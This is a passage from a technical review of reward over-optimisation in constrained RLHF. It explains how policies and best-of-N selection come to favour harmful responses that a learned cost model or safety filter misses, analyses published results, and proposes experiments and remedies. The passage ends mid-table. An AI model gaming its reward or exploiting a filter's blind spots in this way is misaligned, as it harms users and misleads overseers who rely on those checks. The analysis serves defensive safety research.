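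Most research on the problem uses a larger "gold" model in place of human labels. Dai, Chen and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), when they reimplemented the constrained method as a baseline. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, plotted the reward model's score against the gold model's, and chose the most conservative of the points where the two diverged. They also replaced the original tanh function, which keeps the multipliers between −1 and 1, with simple clipping. Their version is easier to run than a search during training, but it fixes the threshold in advance, based on the path that one kind of training took.

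They criticise the method for keeping the policy close to the initial model. They argue that a level of reward does not indicate whether the reward model is accurate on the responses that reached it. In their runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the responses used only tokens that its training data made plausible, and on 58.10% when they did not. Two policies with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in how reliable that score is. The same is true of a floor under the harm score, as the earlier comparison of a steady and an alternating λ showed.

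## What if the reward also favours the responses that the cost model misses?

Harmful responses that the cost model misses can also receive a higher reward. Safe RLHF's reward model is trained on helpfulness rankings that don't consider harm, so it can score a harmful answer above a refusal. *RewardBench* (2024), a test suite for reward models, includes the project's first released reward and cost models, named Beaver. On dangerous requests, the Beaver reward model scored the refusal above the harmful answer in only 3% of pairs, while the cost model favoured the refusal in 99%.

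The cost model can offset the reward's preference for plainly harmful answers. But if it gives a missed response the same harm score as a safe one, only the reward and the KL penalty separate the two, and the reward dominates when β is small. An earlier version of the four-response example banned every response with a harm score above 0, then maximised reward minus the KL penalty. With β = 1, true harm was 0.08. The missed response has a reward one point higher than the safe helpful one, and a smaller β magnifies the effect of that difference. True harm rises to 0.20 at β = 0.5, 0.65 at β = 0.25 and 0.999 at β = 0.1, which is the β used in Safe RLHF.

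The same thing can happen at a low multiplier. Suppose the cost model scores missed responses at −1, the same as safe helpful ones, so λ gives them no advantage over those answers. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0, λ settles at about 0.11, which cuts plain harmful responses to 20% of the output. Nearly all the rest are missed responses, and only about 0.1% of the output is safe.

### Contamination and amplification

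Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the reward's contribution without a multiplier. Their procedure draws N responses from a fixed model, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If the filter rejects all N, the procedure returns nothing. They call it "safety hacking" when the procedure returns a harmful response that passed the filter.

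They trace safety hacking to two causes. Contamination is the presence of harmful responses among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the extra probability that reward selection gives them. If 2% of accepted responses are harmful but the procedure returns a harmful one 30% of the time, contamination accounts for 2 percentage points and amplification for the other 28.

The amount of amplification depends on the highest rewards in each group. For any reward level t, let A(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for a harmful sample. If no accepted safe sample exceeds t and at least one accepted harmful sample does, the procedure must return a harmful response. This gives a lower bound:

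P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ.

The first term is the probability that no safe sample exceeds t, and the second removes the cases in which no harmful sample exceeds t either.

Suppose 1% of samples are missed responses with higher rewards than any safe response. If t is the highest safe reward, then A(t) is 0 and B(t) is 0.01, so the bound is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 1% for N = 1, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

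Safe rewards need not have a maximum for this to happen. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if some rising sequence of levels t_N satisfies

N · A(t_N) → 0 and N · B(t_N) → ∞.

These products are the expected numbers of safe and harmful samples above the level. The condition therefore requires a level that rises fast enough that almost no safe samples exceed it, but slowly enough that more and more harmful ones do.

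A highly accurate filter does not rule this out. If one response in a thousand is harmful, passes the filter and has the highest reward, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of selecting such a response, even if the filter classifies every other response correctly. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero, yet safety hacking is still almost certain when the number of samples, N, is large enough.

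Harmful responses don't need a higher average reward either. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. If the reward model's errors are normal and more spread out on harmful responses than on safe ones, the highest-scoring harmful response will overtake the highest-scoring safe one once n is large enough, whatever the gap between the averages.

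### What the experiments found

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on a toy problem. Of the candidate responses, 39% were safe and accepted, 1% were harmful but accepted (the missed responses), and 60% were rejected. The true reward was 0.8 for safe responses and 0.2 for missed ones. They added random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for missed ones.

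With one sample, the rate of safety hacking was 0.023, close to the 1 in 40 accepted candidates that were harmful. With 8,192 samples, the rate was 0.9996, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. A batch of that size contains about 3,200 safe candidates and about 80 harmful ones that the cost model misses. The best safe candidate has a reward of roughly 1.5, and the best missed one has a reward of roughly 2.6.

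The controls confirm that the spread of the errors caused the rise. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate of safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32. When missed responses had a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate was 0.697 at N = 8,192. Choosing at random among accepted candidates kept the rate near its starting level at every N.

The language-model test used 714 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks and 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 was the filter and accepted responses that it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The Beaver reward model ranked the accepted responses, and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged whether the chosen one was harmful.

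A harmful response is returned either when the filter has accepted no safe response to that prompt, or when it has accepted both safe and harmful responses and a harmful one has the highest reward. The next table gives the share of returned responses in each case. The researchers also repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and a different filter, ShieldGemma.

| Filter and reward model | N | No safe response accepted | Harmful response outranks safe ones | Total |
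|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

Drawing more samples made it much less likely that the filter would accept only harmful responses. With Beaver, harmful responses outranked safe ones often enough to outweigh this gain, so the result became less safe. With Skywork they did not, and the result became safer.

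The swap isolates the effect of the reward ranking because it changed only the order of the accepted responses. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the harm labels stayed the same, so contamination did too. The reward distributions are also consistent with an effect of ranking. Relative to their shares of accepted responses, harmful responses were overrepresented among the highest Beaver rewards, while safe responses were overrepresented among the highest Skywork rewards. Beaver's result is unsurprising given its poor record on refusals, although *RewardBench* compares harmful answers only with refusals, not with safe, helpful answers. Skywork's advantage might not last beyond 256 samples, since the theorem depends on rewards too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

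The rise with ShieldGemma is about 2.7 points, and the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so chance could explain part of it. However, these rates leave out attempts in which the filter rejected every candidate, which were 14.2% of attempts at N = 1 and 1.3% at N = 256. As a share of all attempts, harmful responses rose from 10.4% to 14.6%.

All of these rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes. When Llama Guard accepts a response that HarmBench flags, a careful human might agree with either. If HarmBench wrongly flags some detailed but harmless answers, and Beaver ranks those answers highly, part of the measured rise would not be real. Ratings from a second judge, GPT-5-mini, give the finding some support. They penalised both unsafe and useless answers, and they fell as N grew when Beaver ranked the responses.

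### From selecting responses to training a policy

Wachi and colleagues do no training, and their procedure has no multiplier. It differs from a trained policy first in how reward affects the choice of response. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), picking the best of N samples multiplies a response's probability by N · uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the share of the model's responses that earn no more reward than that response. Only the ranking by reward matters, so an advantage of 0.001 points counts as much as one of 10.

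With a KL penalty, the size of the advantage does affect the optimal policy. Suppose again that the cost model misses 1% of responses, and that these earn m points more than safe responses, which all earn the same. The odds of a missed response then grow by a factor of exp(m/β). At β = 0.1, missed responses make up 63% of the output when m is about 0.5, and 99% when m is about 1. At β = 1, the same shares require advantages ten times as large.

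The role of the tails does carry over, at least for normally distributed rewards. If missed and safe responses have average rewards μ_m and μ_s and standard deviations σ_m and σ_s, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of missed to safe responses by

exp((μ_m − μ_s)/β + (σ_m² − σ_s²)/(2β²)).

As β shrinks, the second term grows faster than the first, so the group with the larger spread eventually makes up most of the output, even if its average is lower. With the toy problem's numbers, and rejected responses still excluded, missed responses make up 2.2% of the output at β = 1, 5% at β = 0.5, 50% at β ≈ 0.29 and 99.5% at β = 0.2.

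Safety hacking becomes almost certain in the toy problem even though the errors are normal, and therefore light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) seems more reassuring about light-tailed errors. It proves that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The toy problem doesn't meet the second condition, since its errors are larger on harmful responses. The paper also proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to be light-tailed.

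The amount of optimisation is harder to compare. Researchers often convert N into a KL divergence with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 4.5 for 256 samples and 8.0 for 8,192. By the same formula, a KL divergence of 10 in a trained policy corresponds to selecting from about 60,000 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports that the formula can be far from the exact value. For a model with only two equally likely responses, for example, the exact divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is.

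*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared selection with exponential weighting on 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. As the amount of preference data increased, the reward according to a much larger model followed nearly the same curve under both methods. This supports using selection as a rough guide to the optimal policy, but the study had no safety filter and left policy training to future work.

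### What a soft penalty does below the acceptance line

A filter that accepts every response with a cost score below 0 gives a response scoring −4 no advantage over one scoring −1. A multiplier still favours the lower score. If a harmful response gets that lower score by mistake and also earns more reward, the two advantages add together.

However, the penalty counteracts the reward if a missed response has a higher harm score than a safe one. Suppose a missed response has a harm score of −0.5 and a safe one has a score of −1, but the missed response's reward is one point higher. A filter at 0 accepts both, so the reward still favours the missed response. The safe response's harm score is half a point lower, so a penalty with any λ above 2 reverses that preference. A stronger penalty can therefore reduce exploitation driven by the reward, as long as the cost model still gives missed responses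 higher harm scores than safe ones.

An experiment in *Jev-as-a-Reward* illustrates the value of keeping exact scores for responses that the model judges safe. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts, using Jev's estimated probability that a response was harmless as the reward. In the main run, responses that Jev confidently passed but a separate classifier judged harmful fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the policy's responses to those prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to every response Jev considered more likely harmless than harmful, and 0 to the rest, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. One plausible reason is that the exact probabilities still distinguished some missed responses from safe ones, and the cut-off discarded that information.

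The cut-off also changed how the policy learned. In 92% of the groups of responses sampled for harmful prompts, every response received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. The figure was 70–75% when the reward was the probability itself. Neither version rewarded helpfulness on harmful prompts, so the experiment does not test what happens when helpfulness and the safety score conflict.

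A soft penalty also allows responses that a filter would block. In the example with λ at 0.11, one response in five was plainly harmful. A filter with a threshold of 0 would have removed those responses but kept the harmful ones that the cost model missed.

Training can also make the responses that the cost model misses more common. Each time the policy samples one and receives a high reward, it becomes more likely to produce similar responses, perhaps on other prompts as well. Choosing a rare response from a fixed model doesn't make it more likely next time. Wachi and colleagues expect that methods which repeatedly steer a model towards high scores could amplify filter errors more than independent sampling does, but they did not test this.

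The multiplier λ may not correct the problem, because it falls once missed responses bring the average harm score below the threshold. In Safe RLHF, a lower λ also puts more weight on the reward. If missed responses beat safe ones by a larger margin on reward than on harm score, their advantage grows as λ falls, and the policy moves further towards them.

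## What has been measured in models trained this way?

Human ratings are the best evidence that Safe RLHF works. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful before Safe RLHF and 2.45% harmful after three rounds of it. Alpaca-7B is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt. Some of their evaluation prompts targeted the 14 harm categories, others came from public datasets that they kept out of training, and the rest were a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, in which researchers tried to make the latest model give harmful answers.

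The final model became more helpful as well as less harmful, so it was not refusing everything. Human judges compared its responses with those of the other models, and their preferences put it 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, they would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. GPT-4's preferences gave gains of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

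The harm rate puts an upper bound on how much exploitation occurred. Missed responses are harmful by definition, so they made up at most 2.45% of the final model's output on these prompts, far below the 58.8% in the four-response example at λ = 1. They could still have become more common during training, because the large fall in other harmful responses would have hidden a rise from, for example, 0.5% to 2%. The cost model's score for each response that the crowdworkers labelled harmful would show whether this happened.

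The limit also depends on the crowdworkers recognising harm. The cost model learned from labels that crowdworkers gave under the same scheme, so the model and the crowdworkers could overlook the same kinds of harm. Researchers attacked the current model at the start of the second and third rounds, so the evaluation set contained red-team prompts aimed at the first two trained models but none designed for the final one.

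The result also does not isolate the effect of rising pressure with a fixed cost model. Before the second and third rounds, the team added successful attacks to the prompts and trained new reward and cost models on fresh labels. If a style of harmful response that the cost model missed had spread in one round, the next cost model could have learned to recognise it from those labels.

The third round is closest to the test we want because nobody corrected its cost model before the final evaluation, so the 2.45% includes any exploitation in that round. But a single run with one threshold can't show how exploitation changes with λ.

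### Fixed weights and a plain classifier

In the comparison with fixed weights mentioned earlier, GPT-4 judged each model's responses against Alpaca-7B's. None of the fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues argue that an adaptive multiplier avoids over-optimising either objective because it falls once the model meets the constraint.

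By over-optimising, they mean sacrificing one goal for the other, not exploitation. Their comparison is still some evidence about exploitation, since GPT-4 did not supply the training signal. If high weights had pushed the policy mainly towards missed responses, GPT-4 should have rated those models as less harmless. Instead, high weights seem to have improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, as we would expect if refusals had the lowest harm scores.

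However, the comparison might not reveal a moderate amount of exploitation because Alpaca-7B is a weak baseline. About half of its responses were harmful, so a model could still win most comparisons on harmlessness even if 20% of its own were harmful responses that the cost model missed.

Another test replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier and used the classifier's raw output as the harm score. Harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less than with the cost model. This result alone fits two explanations. The classifier might have given a weak signal, since it had not learned to rank one harmful response above another, or the policy might have exploited more of its errors. The classifier's score during training would help to distinguish them. It would barely improve if the signal was weak, but would improve without a matching gain in GPT-4's ratings if the policy was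 exploiting errors.

Pandit and colleagues report the opposite result. They trained their cost model on safety labels alone, without rankings, and human judges preferred the resulting policy to Safe RLHF's. But the researchers also used different training data and replaced the changing Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, so we can't attribute the improvement to the cost model.

### When the evaluator resembles the cost model

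If the evaluator makes the same errors as the cost model, a policy that exploits those errors appears to become less harmful. In the four-response example, true harm rises from 40% to 60% as λ goes from 0.5 to 1. Measured harm would fall from 19% to 1% if the evaluator missed every harmful response that the cost model misses, and from 21% to 7% if it missed 90% of them. If it missed half, measured harm would be about 30% at both settings.

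Half is a realistic figure for shared errors even between separately developed classifiers. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that the judge model Jev missed. Cost models trained on the same project's data probably share more errors.

The next table lists the main studies by training signal and evaluator. A study that used more than one evaluator has a row for each.

| Study | Training signal | Evaluator | Finding |
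|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A new cost model each round | Crowdworkers | Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% |
| Dai and colleagues | Cost model with fixed or moving weight | GPT-4 | The moving weight gave the best balance |
| Du and colleagues | Preference pairs, with Safe RLHF's unified cost model setting λ | Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models | Better than other DPO methods, worse than Safe RLHF on Safe RLHF's test set |
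| Du and colleagues | Same | GPT-4 | Same order |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Cost model trained on BeaverTails data | Safe RLHF's unified cost model | Harm fell sharply as λ rose |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Same | GPT-4o-mini | Harm hardly changed when choosing the best of several responses |
| Pandit and colleagues | Their own safety classifier | The same classifier | 14 of 120 jailbreak responses unsafe, against 98 for Safe RLHF |
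| Pandit and colleagues | Same | Human judges | More harmless than Safe RLHF on 677 of 1,172 prompts, less on 455 |

The jailbreak result is the clearest case of an evaluator that could not detect exploitation. Pandit and colleagues used the same classifier to train their policy and to count its unsafe responses, so any harmful response the classifier missed counted as safe. The human comparison supports a smaller advantage over Safe RLHF.

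In Du and colleagues' method, the cost model only sets λ, and the policy learns from pairs of responses that annotators have ranked for harm. The policy therefore gains nothing directly from a response whose harm the cost model misses, though such responses can still make λ fall too early. GPT-4's ratings put the main methods in the same order as the cost model's, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. But Du and colleagues note that GPT-4 also tends to rate safer models as more helpful.

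Chittepu and colleagues recommend judging the constraint with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models instead of GPT-4o-mini, because those models score helpfulness and harmlessness almost independently. To detect exploitation, however, an evaluator needs errors that are independent of the training cost model's errors. Safe RLHF's cost models are a poor choice by that standard, because Safe RLHF took its harm categories, labelling scheme and many of its prompts from the project behind BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model.

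In other experiments, Chittepu and colleagues tested three methods that steer a response token by token, and GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from all three as more harmless when λ was higher. This weakens their explanation for the flat ratings in the best-of-several test, which is that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression. A larger λ may have changed the responses more under the token-by-token methods, but errors shared between the cost models could still explain the flat ratings.

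### A check for exploitation in human verdicts

Pandit and colleagues' data allow a more direct check. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the Safe RLHF policy and with their own, scored all the responses with both policies' cost models, and asked human experts to review them. If a policy exploits its cost model, that model should miss more harm in the policy's responses than in another policy's.

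| Policy | Cost model | Responses scored as safe | Harmful among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |

The new classifier missed less harm in its own policy's responses, whereas exploitation should make it miss more. Safe RLHF's cost model had a higher error rate on its own policy's responses, but with only eight cases, the difference could be due to chance. The table therefore shows no clear sign of exploitation.

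A lower number of misses doesn't rule out that the new policy learned to exploit some of the classifier's errors, because the policy may simply give fewer harmful responses of every kind. A better comparison would follow one policy throughout training and measure the share of its harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

The figures for Safe RLHF are also strange. Its cost model scored only 94 of 1,000 responses from its own policy as safe, whereas Dai and colleagues found that most of their final model's responses scored as harmless. Harder prompts, a different model version, or a different way of calculating the scores could account for part of the gap. Those two rows are weak evidence until someone explains the gap.

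### Tasks with a known true cost

Some simulated tasks don't require choosing a judge, because the simulator can count every true violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a Lagrange multiplier on predicted costs and then counted the true costs. In one task, an agent collected objects in a grid world while following an instruction in everyday language to avoid lava, water or grass. GPT-3.5 condensed the instruction, and a smaller language model compared its meaning with a text description of the agent's situation. The predicted cost was 1 if the two were similar enough and 0 otherwise.

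On some tasks, the agents trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made these agents cautious, because the predictor penalised risky moves that broke no rule, such as walking along the edge of a hazard.

Removing the step that condenses the instruction made the predictor worse, and true violations on one map rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode, while the reward stayed about the same. The multiplier could respond only to violations that the predictor detected. This shows that prediction errors can cause real violations, but it does not show that the agent learned to seek those errors out.

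A cost that is always 0 or 1 also gives some protection against exploitation. Consider a single decision. With λ = 0, let H be the share of actions that break the rule, R the share of those violations that the predictor flags, and F the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags. Under the exponential formula for the optimal policy, cost pressure m multiplies the weight of each flagged action by e⁻ᵐ and leaves the others unchanged. The ratio of harmful to safe actions becomes

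H · (1 − R + R · e⁻ᵐ) / ((1 − H) · (1 − F + F · e⁻ᵐ)).

If R is greater than F, this ratio falls as m increases, so true harm never starts to rise. A missed violation has the same cost as a safe action that the predictor correctly leaves alone. The scores in Safe RLHF have no lower bound, so a harmful response that the cost model misses can score below every safe one.

The misses still determine how much harm remains. With H at 50%, true harm falls towards 2.2% as m grows if R is 98% and F is 11%, but only towards 13% if R is 87% and F is 12%. Lou and colleagues measured similar values of R, 98.0% after fine-tuning the smaller language model and 86.6% before.

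A more recent study, *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026), found errors in both directions. It tested planners that had to push a block to a goal without entering a forbidden area or leaving a lane. The two rules conflicted, so the researchers told each planner which one to prioritize. Their own planner, TierCEM, has no multiplier; it samples possible plans and filters them by each rule in order of priority. They compared it with a planner that subtracts weighted penalties, which is closer to using a fixed λ.

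The planners first used exact information from the simulator, then learned predictions of how the block would move and whether a plan would break a rule. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which each planner violated the rule it was supposed to follow.

| Planner | Protected rule | Exact information | Learned predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | Avoid forbidden area | 0.5% | 10.4% |
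| TierCEM | Stay in lane | 10.3% | 3.2% |
| Weighted penalties | Avoid forbidden area | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Weighted penalties | Stay in lane | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Learned predictions led to more violations in three cases and fewer in one, and results varied widely between episodes. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the predicted constraint margins (how far a plan is from breaking a rule) can make the planner too cautious, while errors in the predicted motion can cause violations. The table alone can't separate these effects, because the learned version changed both the predicted motion and the predicted violations.

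Errors in a learned constraint can make a policy more or less safe, because the optimiser steers it away from safe actions wrongly flagged as harmful but not from harmful actions the constraint misses. False alarms around a hazard create a buffer that can prevent real violations. Misses do more damage when the missed actions have lower predicted costs or higher rewards than safe ones, and when there are more possible actions to search. A grid world with three hazards and standard descriptions offers few ways to break a rule undetected. A language model can phrase a harmful answer in many more ways, so we can't assume that its cost model's errors will also lead to caution.

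### The experiment that would measure exploitation

The "gold" models mentioned earlier follow a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced for ordinary rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then tracked the gold and proxy scores while optimising a policy against a proxy. Larger proxies and more training data made the gold score less likely to fall as the proxy score rose, but it could still fall.

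Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with public models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Neither study included a constraint or a multiplier.

To adapt the design, researchers could use a gold harm model to label responses, then train a cost model on those labels and freeze it. They would train several policies against it, all with the same starting model, reward model and β. The thresholds would range from one the starting model already meets to one no policy can meet. The runs would also compare a fixed λ with the standard update and a PID controller.

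In each run, the researchers would record λ, the reward and the average harm score at every update, along with any normalisation needed to calculate the cost pressure. At regular intervals, the gold model would label a sample of responses. They could then compare the harm scores of harmful and safe responses to the same prompt, and check whether true harm starts to rise when the covariance formula predicts it will.

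A control run would use the gold model as the cost model. Its harm scores would contain no errors by the experiment's standard, so a rise in harm would point to another cause, such as unstable training. Comparing runs with the same average harm score would test the effect of oscillation.

The gold model would show whether the mechanism operates, but not how often it affects cost models that learn from people. Measuring that would require the same runs with a cost model trained on human labels, plus fresh human labels throughout training. Detecting a rise in missed responses from 2% to 10% of the output takes about 140 labelled responses at each checkpoint, by the usual statistical standard. Four thresholds, three ways of setting λ, three random seeds and ten checkpoints per run would require about 50,000 labels. This is large but realistic, since the third round of Safe RLHF alone used 33,300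 ranked pairs.

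## Which changes to training reduce exploitation?

A developer can weaken the penalty, make the harm score more conservative, limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, or collect new labels during training. The first three changes reduce what the policy gains from the cost model's errors but don't correct them. Only new labels show which low-scoring responses are harmful.

### Caps and rectified penalties

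The simplest remedy is an upper limit on λ. If a missed response scores Δ points lower than a safe one, the penalty multiplies its odds relative to the safe response by e^(λΔ/β), so a cap on λ limits this factor. In the four-response example, missed responses score 2 points lower than refusals. With β = 1, a cap of 0.5 limits the factor to 2.7 and a cap of 2 limits it to 55. With β = 0.1, even a cap of 0.5 allows a factor of about 22,000, so the right cap depends on β. A low cap may also leave the policy above the threshold.

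Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method that Pandit and colleagues propose, drops the multiplier's update altogether. It uses a fixed λ and a rectified penalty, which is zero unless the average harm score exceeds the threshold:

maximise E[r] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d).

Apart from the usual KL penalty, the training gradient is ∇E[r] − λ · ∇E[c] while the average cost is above d and ∇E[r] otherwise, so each batch gets either the full cost penalty or none.

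Pandit and colleagues object that guarantees for adaptive multipliers cover only the average over training, and that averaging the parameters of many large models is infeasible. They add that λ is laborious to tune and that updating it makes training unstable. Their own theorem applies to the optimal policy itself. It states that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, this policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the threshold and exceeds the threshold by at most ε.

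The proof uses the fact that a policy gains nothing from a violation once the penalty exceeds the extra reward. With rewards between −R and R, however, the extra reward can be as large as 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε to keep the violation within ε. Suppose that R = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, and that one response has a reward of 1 and exceeds the threshold by 0.15, while the other has a reward of −1 and meets the threshold exactly. Always giving the first response yields 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the optimal policy violates the threshold by more than ε. The corrected bound is weak at the published setting of λ = 20. The cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, so with rewards between −10 and 10 the bound would allow a violation of 1, the whole range of the score.

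A fixed rectified penalty also works like a multiplier μ that adjusts instantly and cannot exceed λ, because for a violation v, λ · max(0, v) is the largest value of μv for any μ between 0 and λ. In the plain formulation, the fixed penalty and the capped multiplier have the same optimal policy. The next table shows true harm in the four-response example with β = 1.

| Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
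|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Rectified average, threshold −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rectified average, threshold −3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Rectified for each response, limit 0 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of −1, an ordinary multiplier settles at 0.54. A rectified penalty with any larger weight leads to the same policy because it switches on and off, averaging a strength of 0.54. It would be on for about 54% of updates with a weight of 1 and only about 3% with a weight of 20. But at a weight of 20, each of those updates would push the policy towards low scores as hard as a multiplier of 20 would, so large policy steps could still overshoot. The guarantee doesn't help here because it covers only the learned score.

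In the last row, each response's score is rectified (negative scores become 0) before averaging, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) proposes. A response gains nothing from scoring below 0, so true harm keeps falling as λ rises, although the reward can still favour missed responses when β is small. The paper reports that about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training, compared with a few under its method. If the cost model made those judgements, these figures show fewer positive scores but not necessarily less harm. Pandit and colleagues reject per-response enforcement during training because they expect it to require a brittle search for the worst violation, but averaging rectified scores doesn't require that search.

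Human judgments support Certifiable Safe RLHF more strongly than its theorem does. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty separately, then tested the four resulting policies on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of attempts to get harmful answers. Both people and WildGuard, a classifier not used in training, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
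|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Rectified | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The order was the same on their own prompts, where people judged 64.0%, 70.3%, 75.3% and 93.6% of responses safe. With both changes, true harm clearly fell. The effect of the penalty alone is less certain, since a difference of 10.5 points on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 5. The runs probably also differed in cost pressure, so the rectified penalty may have worked better because it applied more of that pressure, not because it caused less exploitation.

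It is unclear how strongly the penalty pushed the policy. The published settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which a score between 0 and 1 can never meet, so the penalty was always active unless the code reverses the sign. The effect could depend on the penalty's weight. When the example's harm scores are converted to the same range with σ(c), true harm reaches a minimum of 0.27 at a weight of about 5, but is 0.83 at a weight of 20. The minimum is lower than the 0.40 for the original scores because σ compresses the differences between low scores.

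The closest published test of a cap on λ compares a λ that moves between 3 and 10 with a fixed λ of 30. With the moving λ, Pandit and colleagues' classifier still labeled many responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe. With the fixed λ, it labeled every response safe, but many earned low rewards. The same classifier supplied the training signal, so heavy exploitation of its errors could also have produced the all-safe result.

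### A more cautious harm score

A developer can also train several cost models and distrust a low harm score when the models disagree. Researchers developed this method for rewards, where caution means using a low estimate. The sign has to change for costs, because the cautious estimate of harm is a high one.

| Rule | Rewards | Harm scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Lowest score in the ensemble | Highest score in the ensemble |
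| Charge for disagreement | Mean − w · variance | Mean + w · variance |

Suppose three cost models score a missed response at −4, −3.5 and +2, and a refusal at −2.2, −2 and −1.8. Taking the highest score for each gives +2 and −1.8, which favours the refusal because its cost is lower. Taking the lowest, as one would for rewards, gives −4 and −2.2, which favours the missed response. Adding the disagreement penalty with w = 0.5 raises the missed response's cost to +1.9, but subtracting it by mistake lowers the cost to −5.5 and so rewards disagreement.

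Coste and colleagues tested both rules on ensembles of five reward models. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score did not fall under either rule. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model, although averaging the five models still led to over-optimisation. Under PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2 and performed noticeably worse as a result.

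*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single reward model to score cautiously. The researchers repeatedly chose the highest-scoring of 64 responses and trained the reward model to lower that response's score relative to ordinary responses, while still fitting the human preferences. Scores fall most easily where the preference data provide little support for them. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts and used a larger language model to compare its summaries with human ones.

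| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
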